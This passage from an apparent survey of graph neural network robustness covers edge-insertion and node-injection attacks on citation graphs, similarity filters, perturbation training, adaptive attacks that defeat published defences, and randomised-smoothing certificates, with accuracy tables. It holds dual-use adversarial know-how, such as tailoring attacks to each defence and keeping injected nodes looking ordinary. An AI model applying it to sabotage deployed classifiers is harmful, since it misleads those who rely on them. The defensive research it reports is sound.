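Lei and colleagues tested the principle on generated two-class graphs, training each model on one graph and testing it on another with the same or the opposite kind of homophily. When both graphs were strongly homophilous, EvenNet scored 95.3%, and GPR-GNN, which uses neighbours at every distance, scored 95.9%. When the test graph was heterophilous, GPR-GNN fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while EvenNet scored 94.6%. A third version penalised the odd steps without removing them. With weaker homophily,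 reversing it left GPR-GNN at 56.2%, the version with the penalty at 78.1% and EvenNet at 82.6%, so models that relied less on direct neighbours coped better with the change.

Real attacks are less extreme but create the same kind of mismatch. After Metattack changed 20% of the edges in Cora, Lei and colleagues measured a homophily of 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part. For two-step neighbours the values were 0.52 and 0.65, so the gap was about half as large. The mismatch also helps explain why Metattack does most of its damage through training. It lowers homophily mainly around the papers the model learns from, and the model then applies the wrong pattern to the others.

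The next table gives accuracy on all test papers after Metattack and MinMax, both with a budget of 20%.

| Model | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | Cora, MinMax | Citeseer, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 58.6% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| GCN | 63.8% | 62.0% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Jaccard filter | 68.3% | 63.4% | 73.0% | 68.4% |
| GNNGuard | 76.0% | 68.6% | 73.2% | 66.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 75.3% | 68.2% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
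| GPR-GNN | 76.3% | 69.6% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| EvenNet | 77.7% | 71.0% | 78.4% | 73.5% |

EvenNet did best in every column. GPR-GNN, which also uses direct neighbours, came within 1.5 points of it, so ignoring direct neighbours explains only a small part of EvenNet's lead over the GCN. The figures are averages over five splits with no measure of spread, and some of these small differences may be due to chance. On the unattacked graphs with 60% of the papers labelled, EvenNet was between 0.6 and 1.5 points less accurate than GPR-GNN.

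Zhu and colleagues also allowed Metattack to change 20% of Cora's edges, but they measured 32.0% for the GCN, 45.1% for Pro-GNN and 48.3% for GPR-GNN, each about 30 points below the results above. Only GNNGuard scored about the same in both studies. The two groups must have used different versions of the attack or different model settings, so comparisons of defences are only meaningful within one study.

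### A filter trained on other graphs

The filters described so far use hand-written rules. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, instead train a model to recognise inserted edges. Their method, ProGAP, starts with a large graph unrelated to the one it will protect, such as PubMed or a network of products sold online. The researchers attack this graph themselves, so they know which edges are false, and train a detector to tell them from the original ones.

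For each edge, the detector combines the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features with a score from a GCN, which also takes the structure around the nodes into account. A learned weight balances the two scores.

To adapt the detector to a new graph without retraining it, ProGAP learns two *prompts*, which are lists of numbers that it adds to the features of certain nodes. One prompt is for nodes in areas where many nodes have few links, and the other is for nodes in areas where many differ from their neighbours. ProGAP then deletes the edges with low scores and trains a classifier on the rest.

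Xue and colleagues attacked Cora-ML with Metattack at budgets of 25% and 50% of the edges. The ProGAP row in the table is for the version trained on PubMed. GPR-GAE, the other learned filter in the table, trains on the graph it protects.

| Defence | No attack | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 83.9% | 60.0% | 38.9% |
| Jaccard filter | 84.5% | 62.6% | 41.9% |
| GNNGuard | 85.4% | 59.4% | 41.4% |
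| GCN-SVD | 81.3% | 74.7% | 46.4% |
| GPR-GAE | 74.8% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| ProGAP | 82.0% | 78.6% | 77.3% |

The Jaccard filter and GNNGuard worked well against Nettack but hardly helped here. Metattack's edges look more ordinary than Nettack's, and a rule based on similarity may miss most of them. Gu and colleagues likewise argue that earlier filters find only a small share of the edges inserted in a strong attack. But GNNGuard's poor result conflicts with the two studies in which it resisted Metattack on Cora. It scored 74% and 76% in those studies with 20% of the edges changed, and 58% in the study by Xue and colleagues with 25% changed. The additional changes are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

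ProGAP lost fewer than five percentage points of accuracy even when the attack changed half as many edges as the graph contained. A version trained on product networks did nearly as well as the one trained on PubMed, so inserted edges seem to have features in common across very different graphs. Word similarity is one of these features but not the only one. Without the cosine score, accuracy at the 25% budget fell from 78.6% to 65.9%, and without the GCN's score it fell to 67.7%. This partly separates the effect of dissimilar text from that of other signs of an attack, and the two seem about equally useful for detection.

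Two results for the version trained on a network of computer products appear in the table under two different datasets, identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The results for the PubMed version do not have this problem.

### Training with perturbations

Another way to protect a model is to disturb it during training, so that it learns weights that are less sensitive to small changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, observe that earlier methods disturbed the features, the edges or the weights, and that all three end up changing the network's hidden values. For a linear layer with adjacency matrix A, features X and weights W, changing the edges by Δ gives

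(A + Δ) X W = A X W + Δ X W

The second term is added to the layer's output. The method, PerturbEmbedding, therefore adds small disturbances directly to the hidden values. These can be random, or a second network can generate them to be as harmful as possible while the GNN is trained to resist them.

Unlike most defences, this one slightly improved accuracy on unattacked citation graphs. With random disturbances, a GCN's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.1% on Cora and from 76.7% to 78.0% on Citeseer, though results varied between runs by about as much as these gains. Yang and colleagues also report better accuracy than an ordinary GNN after Metattack and another attack had changed 5% of the edges. Random disturbances improved accuracy on the clean graphs about as much as harmful ones did, so part of the benefit may come from less overfitting.

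The equation does not show that a model that resists small disturbances will also resist inserted edges. An attacker's budget limits the number of edges, not the size of the change in the hidden values. One link between a paper with few neighbours and a paper with extreme values can cause a much larger change than the disturbances used in training. The comparison methods that disturbed edges only removed them, so those models were not trained on the false links that attackers mostly add.

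Perturbed training is a weaker test of the homophily explanation than filtering edges is. It leaves the dissimilar neighbours and the averaging in place while making the model less sensitive in general, so an improvement could have many causes.

### What the defences cost

Defenders rarely know whether someone has altered their graph, and most graphs are probably intact. Gu and colleagues therefore argue that a filter should first preserve accuracy on clean data. In their tests, only the SVD filter clearly failed to do this, losing more than two points of accuracy.

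With a threshold of 0, the Jaccard filter keeps nearly all genuine links. A stricter threshold would catch more false links, but it would also delete genuine ones, because linked papers often have few words in common. For example, two papers with 20 words each that share three of them have a similarity of 3/37, or about 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 would delete a citation between them even if they were on the same topic.

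Filters that compare predicted topics can remove genuine citations between topics. Cora-ML has roughly 1,700 of these, and some may be useful evidence. Gu and colleagues also cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in his work on "weak ties" that the few links between separate groups can be disproportionately important.

Deleting links can also leave a paper with no neighbours, especially in citation graphs, where many papers have only one or two links. Gu and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first keeps at least one link for every paper. The second finds a set of links that keeps the whole graph connected, then deletes only links outside that set.

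Similarity filters do worst where homophily is low. Zhu and colleagues found that on FB100, the Facebook network with an *h* of 0.53, GNNGuard had the best accuracy of all the models on unattacked targets, but Nettack reduced it from 67.2% to 0.6%. On the patent graph, it fell from 28.3% to 9.4%. When genuine neighbours are often dissimilar, low similarity no longer marks a link as false, and a filter may keep the attacker's links or, as on Chameleon in the 2026 benchmark, delete every link in the graph. GraphSAGE-SVD, which does not compare features, kept 60.0% accuracy on FB100, but this was only two points more than the classifier without edges, so even the most successful defence gained little from the graph.

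## Adaptive attacks and robustness certificates

Defences against inserted edges lose much of their apparent benefit once the attacker takes the defence into account. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed such adaptive attacks for seven well-known defences, and almost half of the defended models did worse under them than a plain GCN. Robustness certificates give mathematical guarantees, but these are weak for models that rely heavily on a node's neighbours. On Cora, one method could guarantee for only about 13% of papers that a GCN's prediction would stay correct after any single edge insertion.

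### Upper and lower limits

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. If the best known attack on a theory paper needs four inserted edges to change its predicted topic, the model withstands at most three. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no attack of a given size can change the prediction. With a certificate for one edge, the largest number of inserted edges the model can always withstand for this paper is one, two or three. Stronger attacks and better proofs narrow this range.

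Most researchers test a proposed defence by attacking an undefended GCN and then running the defended model on the altered graph. This tests only whether the defence withstands edges chosen to harm the undefended GCN, so the resulting upper limit on robustness may be far too high.

### Adapting an attack to each defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by strategy and chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. The seven are the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, GRAND, the low-rank defence GCN-SVD, Soft-Median-GDC and RGCN. Soft-Median-GDC is closely related to the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion. RGCN stores a mean and a variance for each hidden value and gives less weight to values with high variance.

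The adaptive attackers know the data, the model's weights and the defence. Against a single target, the most effective method was usually brute force, which tests every possible change to the edges of the target and its neighbours on the defended model, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. This is too slow for attacks on the whole graph, which use gradients instead.

Gradient-based attacks often fail against a defence with a hard threshold. If a filter deletes every edge with a similarity below 0.1, a tiny increase in the strength of such an edge has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and tells the attacker nothing about the edge. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed or replaced such steps while searching for an attack, then measured accuracy with the complete defence in place.

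| Defence | Main changes during the search |
|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | Consider only edges that the filter would keep |
| GCN-SVD | Replace the low-rank step with a smooth approximation |
| Pro-GNN | Drop the rank penalty and attack several copies trained from different random starts |
| GNNGuard | Let gradients through for edges below the similarity threshold |
| RGCN | Increase a small constant to avoid numerical errors |
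| GRAND | Keep the randomness in training fixed and start from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Measure distances to all papers, not just neighbours, and start from an attack on another model |

A first working attack took about half an hour for the Jaccard filter and three days for GCN-SVD. GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, so most inserted edges nearly vanish before the GCN uses the graph, and Nettack wastes its budget on them. The adaptive attack estimates in advance which edges will survive:

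compressed(A + Δ) ≈ compressed(A) + Δ ∘ W

Here Δ contains the attacker's changes, ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and W estimates how much of each new edge remains after compression, so an edge with a weight of 0.05 almost disappears. Papers with many links dominate the strongest patterns, so edges between them tend to have high weights, and the attack inserts edges there.

Changing only 2% of the edges reduced the model's accuracy to below 24%. Zhu and colleagues had measured about 60% for a similar version of GCN-SVD after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Metattack did much less damage with ten times as many changes because it was not adapted to the defence. The two studies appear to use the same graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues call theirs Cora ML, but its 2,485 papers, 5,069 links and 1,433 words match the smaller version of Cora.

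This result also casts doubt on the robustness of H2GCN-SVD and GraphSAGE-SVD, which use the same low-rank step and did well under Nettack. Keeping a paper's own words separate from those of its neighbors may make them more robust than GCN-SVD, but their scores against Nettack cannot show this.

### How much robustness disappeared

To compare defences across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached at each budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the papers' words. Below that accuracy, the defender would do better to ignore the graph.

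Suppose a classifier that uses only the papers' words is 65% accurate, and a defended model starts at 83%. Under an ordinary attack, the model's accuracy falls steadily and reaches 65% when 10% of the edges have changed. If an adaptive attack causes the same steady fall by changing only 6% of the edges, the area between the model's accuracy curve and the 65% baseline shrinks by 40%.

The average reduction in the study was also 40%, over all the defences and over both evasion and poisoning. This average includes attacks on single papers, for which the researchers used the whole area under the curve. The 40% is a reduction in area, not a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of the cases.

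Most of the defences that did no worse than the plain GCN were about as robust as it was. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported, and GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora. The comparison was fairly generous to the defences because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned most of them for robustness, though they tuned the GCN in the same way.

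All these figures are upper limits, and they are probably closer to the true values for the GCN than for the defences. Many researchers have attacked GCNs, but adaptive attacks on defences were rare before this study. Mujkanovic and colleagues name only two earlier examples, which the designers of GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC ran on their own models. The defences could therefore be weaker than the study found.

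The budgets for attacks on single papers went up to twice the target's degree, which is enough to change the best possible answer for many papers. Some of the failures at the largest budgets may therefore be reasonable responses to the altered graph. This does not explain the results for attacks on the whole graph, where the budgets were at most 15% of the edges and the measure gave most weight to small budgets.

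Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a filter on ogbn-arxiv that deletes edges between papers with low cosine similarity. The filter helped against an ordinary attack, but under an adaptive attack the filtered model did slightly worse than a GCN without it. This was a single run, so the small difference means little.

Attacks designed for one defence, especially Pro-GNN, often work against others too. The researchers therefore published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A model that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, testing GCN-SVD only on the graphs made for other models would have missed much of its weakness.

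### Shared words and different topics

The edges in these attacks help separate the effect of topic from that of vocabulary. To get past the Jaccard filter, an attacker has to link the target to papers that share at least one word with it. The attacks met this constraint and still joined papers of different classes as often as attacks on a plain GCN did.

The filter leaves the attacker many edges to choose from, as a rough estimate shows. If each paper contains 20 of the 1,433 vocabulary words, and all words are equally common, about a quarter of random pairs share at least one word. A target paper in Cora could be linked to roughly 2,000 papers on other topics. About 500 of these would share a word with it and pass the filter, and the attacker needs only a few.

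Wu and colleagues showed that deleting edges between papers with no shared words undoes much of Nettack's damage. However, an adaptive attacker can do similar damage by connecting papers of different classes that share some words. Both kinds of attack use cross-class edges, but only some of those edges join papers with no shared words, so word overlap is a poor stand-in for class.

The filter deleted only edges between papers that shared no words. Two papers that share one word may still differ in nearly all the others, so the result does not rule out an effect of dissimilar text.

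GNNGuard uses a stricter similarity test, and attacks on it chose node pairs with very similar features. Attacks on GNNGuard, GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC all chose same-class pairs more often than attacks on a plain GCN did. Mujkanovic and colleagues infer that these defences filter out some cross-class edges, which forces the attacker to make other changes.

The share of same-class pairs counts deleted edges as well as inserted ones, so it does not show that the attacks inserted many same-class edges. Attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted the most edges. If an attack inserts eight cross-class edges and deletes two same-class ones, all ten changes lower the graph's homophily, but 20% of the changed pairs share a class.

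Nettack tends to choose partners with few links, but the attacks on GCN-SVD worked best with well-connected papers. Low-degree partners therefore make inserted edges more harmful against some models, but not all. Against every model, the attacks inserted more edges than they deleted.

### Attacks that add new papers

An attacker who links a target to an existing paper cannot change that paper's text. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who add new nodes and choose both their features and their links. In a citation graph, this would mean publishing new papers that cite the target. The study limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have, and keeps every feature within the range found in the data. The attacks take place after the model has been trained.

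Injecting nodes is at least as flexible as inserting edges. Instead of adding an edge between papers u and v, the attacker can add a new paper w, link it to both, and choose its features so that a linear model's scores change by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust w's features to do more damage. Chen and colleagues prove that, against an undefended linear model, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best edge attack with an equal or smaller budget. However, the budget counts nodes for injection attacks and edges for edge attacks, and each injected node can add several edges.

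This freedom also makes the new papers easy to detect. As the attacker adjusts w to do more damage, w's features become less like the target's, and a filter such as GNNGuard can then remove its links. On Cora, the best similarity-based defence was 85.7% accurate without an attack and at least 83.1% after each of the five injection attacks.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed an attack that keeps the new papers similar to their neighbours. For each paper u, they first add up its neighbours' features with the usual degree weights:

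r_u = Σ X_j / √(d_j d_u)

The sum is over the neighbours j, X_j is the feature vector of neighbour j, and d is the degree. The homophily of u is the cosine similarity between r_u and the paper's own features X_u. This measure does not require topic labels, which an attacker may not have.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the target uses the first two, so its vector is (1, 1, 0). Its two neighbours have the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and each neighbour has two links. The target's homophily is 0.95. If the attacker adds a paper with the vector (0, 0, 1) and links it only to the target, the target's homophily falls to 0.80. The new paper's own homophily is 0, because it shares no words with its only neighbour.

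The constraint enters the attack as an extra term. The attacker chooses the new papers to minimise

L − λ × (average homophily of the new papers)

where L gets smaller as the damage increases, and λ controls how much similarity counts. If one version of a new paper has L = −2.0 and a homophily of 0, and another has L = −1.6 and a homophily of 0.5, an attacker with λ = 0 picks the first. With λ = 1, the totals are −2.0 and −2.1, so the attacker gives up some damage and picks the second.

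The table gives the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence against each attack. PGD links the new papers to others at random, MetaGIA and AGIA choose the links using gradients, and TDGIA and ATDGIA use rules to find vulnerable papers.

| Attack | Cora, no constraint | Cora, constraint | ogbn-arxiv, no constraint | ogbn-arxiv, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 55.4% |
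| MetaGIA | 83.6% | 49.3% | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 67.0% | 45.6% |
| No attack | 85.7% | – | 70.8% | – |
| Words only | 61.8% | – | 52.5% | – |

On Cora, every constrained attack reduced the accuracy of the best of these defences to below that of a classifier that uses only the words. However, the constraint makes the attacks somewhat less damaging to an undefended GCN as λ increases.

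Some other defences worked better. The best model with added protection, such as adversarial training, kept at least 75.3% accuracy on Cora under every constrained attack, compared with 87.3% without an attack. This suggests that training a model to be less sensitive can protect it where a similarity filter fails, although these attacks were not designed specifically for the stronger models.

### Harm without a visible loss of homophily

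The constrained attacks do heavy damage even though the similarity between linked papers stays close to its original distribution. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that inserted edges do harm by reducing homophily, because the similarity measure compares words, and two papers with similar words can still give a model opposite evidence about their topic.

Suppose a model adds 0.2 to a paper's theory score for each of four common words and subtracts 3 for a fifth. The target contains the first four words and scores 0.8. A new paper with all five words scores −2.2, although its cosine similarity to the target is 0.89. Linking the two papers changes the target's score to their average, −0.7, so the model misclassifies it. A filter that removes links between dissimilar papers would likely keep this link.

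The results therefore count more against the detector than against the explanation. A new paper has no true topic in the dataset, so the homophily ratio *h* is undefined for its links, and the relevant topic is the one the model would predict. An attack that succeeds through papers the model confidently places in the target's own topic would be stronger evidence against the explanation. Similarity scores cannot show whether that happened here.

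However, relying on predicted topics makes the explanation true almost by definition, because in a linear model a new neighbour can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one only by adding evidence for another topic. The claim about *true* topics is easier to test, but not with node injection.

### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

Even the best adaptive attack leaves open the possibility of a better one. Zhu and colleagues therefore also computed certificates, using a method for graphs that Aleksandar Bojchevski, Johannes Klicpera and Stephan Günnemann published in 2020. The method, called *randomised smoothing*, works for any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions:

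1. Make many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every existing link with a probability of 0.4 and add every missing link with a probability of 0.001.
2. Classify the target in each copy.
3. Take the most common topic as the prediction.
4. Use that topic's share of the votes to calculate how many changes could not alter the result.

Suppose the model predicts theory in 90% of the copies, and an attacker deletes one of the graph's genuine links. Before the attack, 60% of the copies contained this link. Even if the model predicted theory in all of them, at least 30 of the 90 percentage points must have come from the 40% of copies without the link, so the model predicted theory in at least three quarters of those. After the attack, nearly all copies lack the link, so the model still predicts theory in at least about 75% of them and the majority prediction cannot change.

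An inserted link, however, goes from appearing in only 0.1% of the copies before the attack to 60% afterwards, because the noise deletes it from the rest. If theory had 99% of the votes before the attack, the other 1% could include every copy with the false link. Theory might then get no votes from the 60% of new copies that contain the link, and lose.

The next table gives the share of votes that the leading topic needs if the calculation treats all other topics as a single rival.

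| Attacker's change | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| One deletion | 80% |
| Two deletions | 92% |
| Three deletions | 97% |
| One insertion | 99.92% |

More random links would make insertions easier to certify, but in a sparse graph they can soon outnumber the genuine links. Cora has about 3.1 million unlinked pairs of papers, so linking each pair with a probability of only 0.001 adds about 3,080 random links to each copy. The noise also deletes about 2,030 of the 5,069 genuine links, leaving roughly as many genuine links as random ones. If the random links join papers of the same class at the chance rate of about 17%, the graph's homophily falls from 0.80 to about 0.49. With a probability of 0.01, random links would outnumber genuine ones by about ten to one.

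### Certified results on Cora

Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies to find the leading topic and a million to estimate its share of the votes. Because the share is an estimate, each certificate holds with 99% probability. The middle columns below give the average number of deletions and insertions the method could certify for correctly classified papers.

The last column comes from a separate setting in which the noise only adds links. A guarantee against two insertions there would require the leading topic to get more than 99.9999% of the votes, which a million copies are too few to confirm. The published total of certified insertions per test paper therefore equals the share of all test papers that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee against one insertion.

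| Model | Accuracy with smoothing | Deletions | Insertions | Certified against one insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.4% | 1.75 | 0.06 | 13% |
| GAT | 79.8% | 1.85 | 0.08 | 19% |
| CPGNN | 75.4% | 2.24 | 0.14 | 17% |
| GraphSAGE | 79.6% | 2.43 | 0.13 | 28% |
| H2GCN | 79.3% | 3.90 | 0.46 | 42% |
| FAGCN | 76.5% | 4.25 | 0.57 | 43% |
| GPR-GNN | 74.9% | 4.35 | 0.63 | 43% |
| APPNP | 72.0% | 8.52 | 1.86 | 69% |

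For every model, the method certifies robustness to far more edge deletions than insertions. Attackers mostly insert edges, so the guarantees are weakest against the most common kind of attack. Part of the difference comes from the noise levels, so it does not directly measure how much more harmful an insertion is.

The last six models in the table keep a paper's own features separate from its neighbours', and all six have better certificates than the GCN and GAT with both kinds of noise. This fits the idea that the aggregation step causes the vulnerability. The certificates could also be better simply because these models use the graph less. The result for APPNP suggests this, since Zhu and colleagues set it to give 90% of the weight at each step to the prediction from the paper's own text.

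A classifier that uses only the papers' words and ignores the graph keeps 64.6% accuracy on Cora's test papers under any edge attack, not far below the 69% that APPNP can guarantee against one inserted edge. On Citeseer, the words-only classifier's accuracy is 67.7%, above the 66% that APPNP guarantees.

The models also rank differently by certificate than by accuracy under attack. GPR-GNN has much better certificates than CPGNN, but it was less than half as accurate on Cora targets under Nettack. One reason is that a certificate applies to the model's majority vote over noisy copies of the graph, while Nettack attacked the ordinary model. The budgets also differ, since Nettack could change as many edges as the target node had.

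### The gap between certificates and attacks

For a GCN on Cora, the lower limit on robustness from certificates and the upper limit from attacks are far apart even for a single edge change. The certificates cover about 17% of the papers that the smoothed GCN classifies correctly. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, 68% of correctly classified targets kept their prediction under the strongest one-edge evasion attack.

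The two figures give a rough range of 17% to 68% for the share of papers that can withstand any one-edge attack. The range is rough because the figures describe different models and papers, one being for a smoothed GCN and the other for an ordinary GCN with specially chosen targets.

Much of the gap probably comes from the certificates. Randomised smoothing makes worst-case assumptions about every vote and uses no information about how a GCN works. Its certificates must therefore cover a classifier that changes its prediction whenever one particular false link appears, even if that link is far from the node being classified. A two-layer GCN with fixed weights cannot respond to such a distant link.

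The gap is wider at larger budgets. The adaptive attacks on the whole graph changed up to 15% of the edges (about 760), while the average certificate covers fewer than two insertions for every model in the table. At budgets that large, attacks provide the only evidence about these models.

These certificates also hold only if the model's weights are fixed, so they cover evasion but not poisoning attacks such as Metattack, which do their damage through training. The voting argument could in principle include training, but that would require training a new model on every noisy copy, or a million training runs for a million copies.
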